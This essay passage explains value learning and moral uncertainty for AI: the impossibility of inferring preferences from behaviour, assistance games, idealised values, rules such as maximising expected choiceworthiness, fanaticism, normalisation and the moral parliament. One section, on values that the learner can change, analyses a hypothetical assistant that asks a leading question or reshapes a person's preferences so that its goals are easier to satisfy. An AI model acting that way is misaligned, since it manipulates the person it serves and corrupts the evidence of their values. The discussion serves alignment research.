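|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Noisily rational | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
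| Friendship | Perverse | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pleasure | Noisily rational | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pleasure | Perverse | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The two friendship rows add up to 0.5, so the assistant has learned nothing about what Charlie values. (If a perverse person always picked the worse option, the credence in friendship would be 0.44, because perversity would then explain the choice slightly better than noisy rationality does.) Even after ten choices in favour of his friends, the assistant would be almost certain that Charlie either values friendship and chooses well or values pleasure and chooses badly, but it would still think these equally likely.

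A different prior would help. If the assistant begins with only a 0.1 credence that Charlie is perverse, one evening raises its credence that he values friendship to about 0.80, and further evenings bring it closer to 0.9. In this example, it can't exceed 0.9 however long the assistant watches, because 0.9 was its initial credence that Charlie chooses sensibly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.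 One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour, which is enough to prove the result. They add, from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an AI does in this position, its loss on some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear if the observer watches a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity between values and mistakes can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

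Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data, doesn't reliably reveal a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure. The first is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. The second is that they value each thing they do for its own sake, at the moment of doing it. The third is that everything they do is bad by their own standards and they always choose the worst available action. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and every other explanation must also contain enough information to generate that behaviour. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish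 a Charlie who loves his friends from a Charlie who dislikes them and consistently chooses badly.

The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably much longer, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody could derive such details from a general idea of rationality.

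The result assumes that behaviour is the only evidence and that any planner is allowed. The argument about simplicity also assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Asking Charlie what he values doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is behaviour too, and his answer is informative only if people mostly mean what they say.

That seems a very safe assumption, and the theorem doesn't show that good assumptions are hard to find. People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake. An AI could learn many of these from human writing, but its designers would still have to decide to trust those judgements, because the data can't determine which judgements to trust.

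### Assistance games at scale

When researchers know what people are trying to do, they can learn how people plan from data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) did this in a version of the building game Minecraft. A player and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the player sees the blueprint. They gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

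AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. It then searches through sequences of actions and scores them by their average reward across the blueprints that are likely given its predictions. This average is much like the inner sum in Dewey's formula. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to learn to predict and act at the same time, gave the player almost no help.

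The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used to train them. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of how players behave. The models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

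With the best assistant, a simulated player needed 179 building actions instead of 245, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3%. Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of help. For helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

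These results show that an assistant can be useful even when it is unsure which of an enormous number of goals a person has. But the researchers could learn how people plan only because they had given each player a goal, and nobody can give Charlie his idealised values and then watch how he pursues them.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In each round, the human sees their own current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds. Over time, the pair's average reward is at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computational difficulty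 is false. However, the assistant in these games sees the true reward after every round, while Charlie's assistant would have no such signal for his idealised values.

### From present values to idealised values

An assistance game also assumes that the human knows θ. Charlie may know what he wants now, but he doesn't know what he would want after months of reflection. His behaviour is evidence about his idealised values only through what it shows about his present values, so the assistant has to model both how his present values produce his behaviour and how reflection would change those values.

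For example, suppose the assistant is 88% sure that Charlie currently cares only about pleasure. It estimates that 60% of people with that view would keep it on reflection, and that 5% of people who now care about friendship would stop caring about it. The probability that Charlie's idealised values include only pleasure is then 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.05, or about 0.53. If the assistant became certain that Charlie currently cares only about pleasure, the probability would rise only to 0.6. Watching him for longer can't raise it further unless his behaviour also indicates how he would reflect.

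The 60% is much harder to estimate than the 88%, and it depends on which idealising procedure the designers chose. The assistant could study people who changed their minds after long thought, or look at which arguments have persuaded Charlie before. His other values are evidence too. If he has always wanted to hear the truth about his health, even when it was unpleasant, he may well come to object to friends who aren't real.

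In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for inferring preferences from people's mental models instead of their behaviour. Its basic unit is the partial preference, which compares a few imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight. Armstrong accepts that treating these mental comparisons as preferences is itself a normative assumption. To find preferences a person isn't currently thinking about, the AI would work out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation might create the preference it was meant to discover.

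The learner then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. It puts the resulting preferences on a common scale and adds them up by weight. Preferences about preferences can change the weights. Suppose Charlie's preference for pleasant evenings has a weight of 5 and his preference for real friends has a weight of 3. He also wishes he cared less about comfort, and this wish halves the first weight to 2.5, so his preference for real friends now counts for more. Preferences about very unusual situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight because familiar concepts may no longer apply there.

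Armstrong's method corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy, the method keeps the desire for happiness and drops the plan. It doesn't predict where long reflection would end, so the assistant wouldn't need the 60% estimate. But it gives up much of what idealisation was supposed to achieve, since a cruel person with no wish to be kinder would end up with a cruel utility function.

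Some of the steps are also very hard. Someone who values pleasant conscious experiences may have no idea which physical systems have them, so it is unclear how to extend that preference to every possible situation. People also tend to reject values that others impose on them. If a machine told them what they really wanted, almost everyone would be inclined to disagree, and it isn't clear how a method for calculating their values should treat that reaction. Armstrong put the chance that this route would lead to a safe AI at at least 10%.

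Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collect evidence about how reflection would change people's values by asking people which values are wiser. Their process gathers values from a group of users and describes each on a card. It then builds a "moral graph", in which each link marks one card as wiser than another in a particular context. For example, when someone is choosing between real company and an easier substitute, one card might describe seeking comfort and another being known by people who could have walked away. If many people considered the second wiser, Charlie's assistant would have some reason to lower its 60% estimate.

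This is more relevant to idealised values than a record of what people choose is. But the people who make these judgements haven't finished reflecting either, and they aren't Charlie. A link could record a real improvement that most people would recognise, or a widely shared prejudice.

### Values that the learner can change

A learner that gets its values from people may have an incentive to influence them. Suppose the assistant can ask Charlie, with no penalty for either, a neutral question that would reveal his idealised values or a leading question after which he always says that only pleasure matters. If the assistant takes every answer at face value, it will prefer the leading question, because it would then always move Charlie into the simulation and count this as +1. The neutral question has an expected value of 0.7.

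A learner that updates correctly avoids this mistake. It knows that the leading question always gets the same answer, so the answer leaves its credences at 0.7 and 0.3. Moving Charlie in would still be worth −5.3, so its best option after the leading question would be to leave him out, for a value of 0. It therefore asks the neutral question. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, finds that this kind of incentive can be removed completely for learners that have a probability distribution over utility functions, though that form may be too restrictive.

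Dewey's learner has similar protection against wireheading, which is tampering with one's own reward signal. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that the learner's values change through an abstract rule rather than a physical process, so it gains nothing by editing the file that stores them. But the same rule defines which actions and observations can change its values. If the designers count answers to leading questions as good evidence, the learner will have a reason to ask such questions.

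The protection also assumes that the assistant's questions can't change Charlie's idealised values. A month in the simulation might change what he would want on reflection, as well as what he says. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formally model such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model lets the person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does, whereas an ordinary decision problem uses one reward function to evaluate every event. The old and new functions may evaluate the same event differently.

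If Charlie objects to the simulation before he enters and loves it a month later, the assistant has to decide which evaluation counts. Using the later one would reward the assistant for making him easy to please. Using the earlier one would prevent it from helping him develop a taste for anything he now dislikes, such as difficult music. It could act only when Charlie would approve both before and afterwards, but that would also rule out the music. Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of alignment and conclude that all of them may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

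The guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues has a related limit. It allows preferences to change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. They show why this condition matters with a game in which the human can send fewer signals than there are possible preferences. With three preferences and two signals, there is always some fixed code that, in hindsight, would have conveyed the right preference in at least two thirds of the rounds. An adversary who chooses each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds can hold the human and assistant to half the rounds on average. They therefore score at least a sixth of a point per round less than that code would have, however long they play. This shows that a guarantee for changing preferences may not hold when preferences react to what the players do. The adversary in the proof is not the assistant,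 so the theorem doesn't establish how often an assistant would manipulate anyone.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable. They cite experiments in which more people favoured a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and surveys in which the order of the questions changed the answers. They think asking people what they want partly creates the preference. They want designers to control how an AI affects people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and the changes don't result from manipulation.

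This is a sensible aim, but the assistant needs some estimate of Charlie's idealised values before it can check whether he would endorse a change on reflection. Until it has a good estimate, it could give extra weight to what he said before it began to influence him, and avoid steps he couldn't reverse, such as a permanent move into the simulation.

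## Three rules for choosing without a parliament

The three most common rules in the literature for choosing an act based on one's credences can lead to three different choices in the same case. Newberry and Ord show this with Kira, who is ordering pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her credence is 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters as well, and 0.1 that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams. She gives the remaining 0.2 to the view that eating pork is forbidden.

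Each of the three welfare views permits only the meal that produces the most welfare. The human view therefore permits only the pie, the vertebrate view only the linguine, and the all-animals view only the curry. The ban on pork permits both the linguine and the curry.

Under My Favourite Theory (MFT), an option is appropriate if the theory with the highest credence permits it. Kira's favourite theory is the human view, so she orders the pie. Under My Favourite Option (MFO), the appropriate option is the one most likely to be permissible. The pie has a 0.4 chance of being permissible, the curry has 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the linguine has 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so she orders the linguine.

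Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) picks the option a with the highest value of

EC(a) = Σ_i p_i × CW_i(a)

where p_i is the credence in theory i and CW_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of a according to that theory. Verdicts of "permissible" and "impermissible" are not enough for this formula. Newberry and Ord think MEC would plausibly choose the curry, because the theories that object to the other meals see much more at stake. The scores below are invented to show how that could happen.

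| Meal | Human (0.4) | Vertebrate (0.3) | All animals (0.1) | No pork (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 2 | −20 | −20 | −50 | −17.2 |
| Linguine | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Curry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pie does badly on any reasonable numbers, but the curry only just beats the linguine. If the all-animals view scored the linguine at −6 instead of −10, the linguine would win with 0.1.

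### How many theories is utilitarianism?

MFT is easy to apply only when it is clear what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. This person finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible. If each counts as a separate theory, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite theory. MFT could then require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong, even when another act is 90% likely to be right.

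A value learner would run into this problem constantly. Its programmers could write "Charlie values friendship" as one hypothesis or as fifty that each give friendship a different weight. Under MFT, that choice could decide whether Charlie enters the simulation.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended MFT in 2014 by counting two theories as one if and only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. They also fixed some smaller faults. Suppose John is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. A careless version of MFT would let him sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, because each act is permitted by one of his two favourite theories. Gustafsson and Torpman don't let him switch to the theory he has just violated. If the favourite theory permits every option, they let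 the next most credible theory decide, so that the agent doesn't choose an act that might be wrong over one that certainly isn't.

Their counting rule has its own problem, which MacAskill and colleagues show with another example. Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions, which disagree only in very rare cases. Her other 2% is in utilitarianism. The rule counts the 98 versions as separate theories because she might one day face one of those rare cases, so utilitarianism becomes her favourite. She must then choose a larger but less equal benefit, even though this is wrong according to all 98 versions.

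Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this objection needs support. The critic might be assuming that people should do what is most likely to be right, which is MFO. But MFO can lead an agent to choose in a cycle. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options as A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two of the three theories prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Someone following MFO would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Alternatively, the critic might feel that the 98 versions belong together. In that case, MFT could adopt a better way to count theories.

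The second part of this reply helps only once someone has stated the better way to count. Until then, Tracy's case is a good reason not to build MFT into a system whose hypotheses differ by small degrees. MFO at least gives the same answer however the programmers divide up the hypotheses, since ten versions of utilitarianism that recommend the same act together add 90% to that act's score.

### Ignoring the stakes

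MFT and MFO both ignore how much is at stake under each theory. With a credence of 0.7 that only pleasure matters to Charlie, both rules require moving him into the simulation, whether the loss under the other theory is −20 or −20,000.

Both rules also exclude compromises that no theory considers best. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine and two patients, could not split the drug under either rule, because splitting has zero chance of being permissible.

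Defenders of MFT have a good answer to some objections of this kind. The complaint that MFT ignores the larger stakes is meaningless without a way of comparing the theories. In an example from Gustafsson, one option is worth 5 on a slightly more credible theory and 1 on its rival, while the other is worth 4 on both. More appears to be at stake on the rival theory, where the options differ by 3 rather than 1. But if the theories don't share a unit, we can multiply all the first theory's numbers by 10 without changing the theory, and the options then differ by 10 on it.

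Susan's case is more resistant, because it needs only a very rough comparison between the theories. Her options scored 50 (human), 0 (chimpanzee) and 49 (split) on one theory, and 50, 100 and 98 on the other. Multiplying the second set by k allows for different units. With equal credences, splitting beats giving everything to the human when k is above 1/48, and beats giving everything to the chimpanzee when k is below 24.5. Someone could be wrong about k by a factor of hundreds and still be right to split the drug.

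### When a 1% theory decides

Sensitivity to stakes can go too far. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. Through an open door on the right, the robot sees a collapsed person who will die unless it controls the flames. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are at home. It has time to help on only one side.

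The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where it would save two people on average instead of one. Its version of deontology, which bases right and wrong on duties, includes a very strong duty to rescue someone in plain and immediate danger, and so favours the right. Utilitarianism scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. Deontology scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology, so MEC gives:

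- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, as deontology recommends, even though its credence in deontology is only 1%. With these scores, it would go right for any credence above 1 in 9,001.

This is fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence dominates a decision because the stakes are very high under that theory. Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition. They call a group of theories a dominant subset if it alone would rank the options exactly as the whole set does, while the remaining theories alone would rank them differently. A dominant subset isn't always a fault. If two theories with almost all the credence cancel out, a third theory with 1% can reasonably break the tie.

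Let k be a number between 0 and 0.5. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, the agent could add further theories with a total credence of at most k that would become a dominant subset. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small. The name refers to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward settles whether to believe in God.

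MEC is Pascalian. Suppose that, under the existing theories, the expected scores of any two options differ by at most 100. Now suppose we add a theory with a credence of 0.001 that ranks the options differently and scores each one more than 100,000 above the next. After weighting by credence, those gaps are still more than 100, so the new theory determines the whole ranking. A smaller credence needs bigger gaps, but MEC puts no limit on their size. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian because it ignores credences.

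Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for MEC. One, the k-trimmed mean, evaluates each option separately. It drops the theories that give the option its lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, does the same with the highest scores, and adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. With k at 0.1, the robot drops deontology, compares −1 with −2, and goes left. They prove that this rule is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of k or less, but is fanatical for any total above k.

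Their other proposal, the highest median, picks the option with the highest median score. An option's median is the score for which at most half the credence is on theories that score the option higher and at most half is on theories that score it lower. The rule isn't fanatical for any k below 0.5. However, if one theory has more than half the credence, the median is that theory's score, so the rule gives the same answer as MFT and would move Charlie into the simulation no matter what was at stake.

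Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that trimming by some moderate k is probably the best compromise. But the right k is hard to choose. Trimming by 0.1 leaves both accounts of Charlie's values in place and keeps him out, whereas trimming by 0.3 removes the friendship account and sends him in. The trimmed mean also brings back the problem of counting theories. With k at 0.1, a theory with a credence of 0.15 is kept in full. If the programmers enter it as three nearly identical theories with 0.05 each, the rule can drop two of them.

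All these results assume that every theory's scores are already on one scale, with a common unit and a meaningful zero. Without that assumption, we couldn't compare the robot's −10,000 with its −2. Szabo and colleagues say that nobody can simply normalise the difference away, because the large numbers express the force of a duty. But the designers chose those numbers, and if they had given deontology −10 and −1 instead, its weighted preference for the right room would have been 0.09, utilitarianism's for the left room would have been 0.99, and the robot would have gone left.

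It is also unclear how bad fanaticism is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects have no feelings. She reads that about 10^19 insects are alive, more than a billion times the number of humans. That number outweighs her very low credence that insects can suffer, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is at least arguably inappropriate, but they point out that the same thing happens with ordinary uncertainty about facts. Some philosophers respond to that problem by capping how valuable an outcome can be, and others by giving outlandish possibilities no credence. Nick Beckstead has argued that any theory that avoids fanaticism must be "timid", meaning that it sometimes turns down an enormous increase in a possible prize to avoid a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. The main way to avoid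 this conclusion is to accept preferences that run in circles.

MEC also raises a practical worry for an AI that learns its theories from people, because anyone who can get it to give even slight credence to a sufficiently extreme theory can control what it does. Harman's Bob, who would break a promise to his daughter because of a few speeches, is a small-scale example.

### Putting theories on one scale

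To apply MEC, we need to know how much a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory is worth on another. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, on which it is wrong not to kill one person to save fifty, with a theory of rights on which it is wrong to do so. Neither theory shows whether more is at stake under one or the other. Gustafsson likens the problem to exchanging currencies. Exchanging pounds for yen doesn't require a world currency, but it does require an exchange rate, and there is no market to set one for moral theories.

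The problem is less serious when theories have a lot in common. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that theories which share strong enough principles can often be compared precisely. Kira's human view and vertebrate view, for example, could count her enjoyment of a meal in the same way and differ only in what they add for the pig. Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of comparing very different theories is not a general argument against hedging.

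Normalisation is one way to handle theories that are very different. It rescales every theory's numbers by a common rule so that each has, in some sense, equal influence. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on every theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argued in 2020 for equalising the variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Under equal range, a theory that puts half the options at the top and half at the bottom has more influence over a typical choice than one that puts most of them near the middle. Equal variance corrects for this by stretching the second theory's scores. AI researchers have since tried a form of this method, known as variance voting, in trained agents.

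Both methods depend on which options are included. If only the available options are included and there are just two, every theory that prefers one gives it the top score and the other the bottom score. The stakes then no longer affect the choice, and the option with more credence behind it wins, as under MFO. The robot would go left, but Charlie would go into the simulation.

Counting all possible options would preserve the difference between a trivial choice and an important one. But total utilitarianism has no best possible option, because a happier world is always possible. The range of values it assigns is therefore infinite, and their variance may be undefined. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by weighting the possible options by a probability distribution taken from the agent's most basic prior credences. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person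 should do now depends on the priors they once had.

Some theories only rank the options, which leaves no gaps to rescale, so for these MacAskill borrows a voting method from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Under each theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. MacAskill weights each score by the credence in that theory and adds the results. If Kira's theories rank the meals as in the table above, the linguine scores 0.8 and the other two meals score −0.4 each.

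Unlike MFO, the Borda rule gives some credit for second place, but it can't distinguish a close second from a distant one. Splitting the drug is nearly as good as the best option on both theories, but because the rule counts only its rank, all three of Susan's options score 0. Equal range takes account of how close the options are and gives splitting 0.97, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only where nobody can calculate expected choiceworthiness.

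A more extreme case is a theory on which most options can't be ranked against each other. Newberry and Ord note that, on one understanding of MEC, even a tiny credence in such a theory leaves the agent unable to rank any options.

### A grant application that changes the winner

Normalising over the available options has a further drawback, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with an example. Abdullah runs a grant programme. He receives an application for cash transfers to poor communities, one for leaflets promoting veganism, and one for eradicating a local disease that affects mostly humans but also some animals. A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with a huge number of randomly chosen chemicals. Abdullah is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Suppose he finds them equally credible.

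The table gives each theory's scores, then the average after normalisation, with and without the migraine application. The equal-variance columns show how many standard deviations each score is above or below the theory's mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance).

| Grant | All species | Humans only | Equal range, three grants | Equal range, four grants | Equal variance, three grants | Equal variance, four grants |
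|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | **0.93** | −0.20 | **0.75** |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | **0.70** | 0.91 | **0.30** | 0.73 |
| Migraine research | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 | – | −1.36 |

Abdullah should fund disease eradication if the migraine application doesn't arrive and cash transfers if it does, even though neither theory would choose the migraine research.

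The reason is easiest to see with equal range. Moving from cash transfers to disease eradication gains 5 points on the all-species theory and loses 1 on the humans-only theory. With three grants, the all-species scores run from 10 to 20, so the gain is half of that range, while the loss is a tenth of the humans-only range. The migraine application stretches the all-species range to 70, which reduces the gain to about 7%. The loss is still 10%, so it now outweighs the gain. The same happens with equal variance, because the standard deviation of the all-species scores rises from about 4.1 to 28.4, while that of the humans-only scores hardly changes. The application also changes the Borda result, from a three-way tie between the original grants to a tie between cash transfers and disease eradication.

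Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that Abdullah should decide as if the migraine application had never arrived. They suggest measuring the spread only over undominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Migraine research is dominated, so it no longer affects the scale, and disease eradication wins in both cases.

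The repair doesn't remove every effect of this kind. Suppose the migraine research had a tiny benefit for humans and scored 10.1 on the humans-only theory. It would then be undominated, and its score of −50 would again stretch the all-species scale, so the grant would go to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not insist that undominated options that aren't chosen should make no difference, since it might be reasonable for a theory to get less when its best available outcome is worse. That seems a weak justification here, where the humans-only theory gains a tenth of a point from an option that Abdullah would never pick.

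In this example he may not need to normalise. Both theories are forms of utilitarianism, and both give 10 to the cash transfers, which benefit only humans. If they count human welfare in the same unit, as Tarsney's approach suggests, he can average the scores as they stand. Disease eradication then averages 12 and wins whether or not the migraine research is an option.

### The case for maximising expected choiceworthiness

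MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat doubt about morality like any other doubt, even though moral truths may be necessary truths. Mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who doesn't know whether the thousandth digit of π is 7 should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is, as expected utility theory recommends.

MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which the two kinds of doubt are hard to separate. Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be very important for her to find out which she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. They find this bizarre. Weatherson has to accept something like it, because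 he would leave the suspicious bottle alone but eat the steak.

This argument supports MEC only where a common scale exists. Gustafsson gave up MFT because of an argument that applies even if the scale is arbitrary. Suppose a woman has equal credence in two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. If it favours T1, she will face a choice between a bold option, worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it favours T2, the bold option will be worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2, and the safe option still 4 on both. Under MFT, she must choose the bold option either way.

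Before she reads the argument, there is a 0.6 chance that it will favour T1 if T1 is true, so that plan's expected value on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The figures for T2 are the same. She can therefore know in advance, without comparing values between theories, that MFT will lead her to follow a plan that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously.

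MFO, the Borda rule, equal range and equal variance all fail in the same way when applied only to the available options, because with two options and two opposed theories, each follows the theory with more credence. Gustafsson also gives a longer version of the case in which the stakes don't depend on what the agent reads. Normalising once over every plan available at the start would avoid the bad result, but the agent's later choice would then depend on options she could no longer reach.

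MEC avoids the trap as long as the exchange rate stays fixed. Let one unit on T2 be worth k units on T1. After an argument for T1, the bold option wins only if 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. After an argument for T2, it wins only if k is above 2. No single value of k makes her choose the bold option both times. With a fixed rate, an agent also gets the same answer whether she settles independent questions one at a time or all together, provided every theory treats them as separate.

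Gustafsson still thinks the rate is arbitrary. Even a universal scale of moral value would only move the problem to how people divide their credence. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice while one assigns twice as much value to everything. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so nothing determines how to divide one's credence between them. He concludes that MEC may still be the best rule available, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory, a requirement that gives little help to people who are uncertain.

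An agent can often manage with a range of rates instead of a single one. MacAskill and colleagues consider Peter Singer's argument that failing to give much of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Critics fear that under MEC any credence in this conclusion would oblige people to give. But there may be some reason to spend the money on oneself, so the answer depends on how the stakes compare. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be wrong to refuse to spend $3,200, then the approximate cost of saving a child's life, for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. They infer that the stakes on Singer's view are at least ten times those on the opposing view, and perhaps less than a hundred times. Someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion should therefore give, and someone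 with less than 1% may keep the money.

By the same reasoning, the designers don't have to defend the figure of −20 for moving Charlie into the simulation. With a credence of 0.7 that only pleasure matters and 0.3 that friendship matters, MEC keeps him out whenever the loss if friendship matters is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the gain if only pleasure matters.

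## How the moral parliament works

MEC keeps Charlie out of the simulation only if someone has put pleasure and friendship on a common scale. The parliamentary model is an attempt to take stakes into account without such a scale. Bostrom sketched it in his 2009 post, when he and Ord had found tricks that worked in a few special cases but no general solution. He called it "a kind of metaphor" and thought it was roughly right, though not literally correct, and he admitted that it left some things undetermined.

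Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Bostrom added what he called an extra trick, in which the delegates act as if an action with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of winning. In fact, the action with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. The trick is meant to stop a bloc with 51% of the seats from having all the power, without making the person act at random.

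Bostrom's example is someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would get their way on most issues but make concessions on the few that matter most to the utilitarians. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, and otherwise live selfishly.

### From credences to a decision

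Newberry and Ord turned the sketch into a more definite procedure. Like the three simpler rules, it takes the person's credences and options as given, so nobody has to decide when to hold elections. In the simplest case, the parliament has 100 seats, one for each percentage point of credence. A larger parliament can represent fractions of a point.

The delegates vote on motions, each of which offers several options, such as what to have for dinner. Newberry and Ord would use common sense to decide which motions to put. They would convene the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly clear. (How many decisions to bundle into one motion turns out to matter a great deal.)

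Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new options to a motion, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, believing that its chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Legal and political theorists had already proposed real lotteries of this kind. Amar (1984) considered electing legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district, so that a candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning the seat. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argued that such a system is democratic and treats voters equally, although it doesn't give power to the majority. Newberry and Ord avoid the related name "random dictator", which suggests that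 one voter gets their way entirely, because their delegates bargain first and the winning ballot may be for a compromise.

Charlie's case shows the effect of the supposed lottery. Suppose he could also visit the simulation in the evenings and keep his real friends. The scores below are invented. Each column has its own scale, so a 1 in one column need not equal a 1 in the other.

| Option | Pleasure account (70 seats) | Friendship account (30 seats) |
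|---|---|---|
| Move in permanently | 1 | 0 |
| Stay out | 0 | 1 |
| Visit in the evenings | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the delegates vote for their first choices, they expect a 70% chance that Charlie moves in and a 30% chance that he stays out. This is worth 0.7 to the pleasure delegates and 0.3 to the friendship delegates. If they all vote for evening visits instead, the pleasure delegates get 0.8 and the friendship delegates get 0.9. Both sides gain, so they agree on evening visits. If the 70 pleasure delegates had known that the most popular option always wins, they could have had him move in without compromising.

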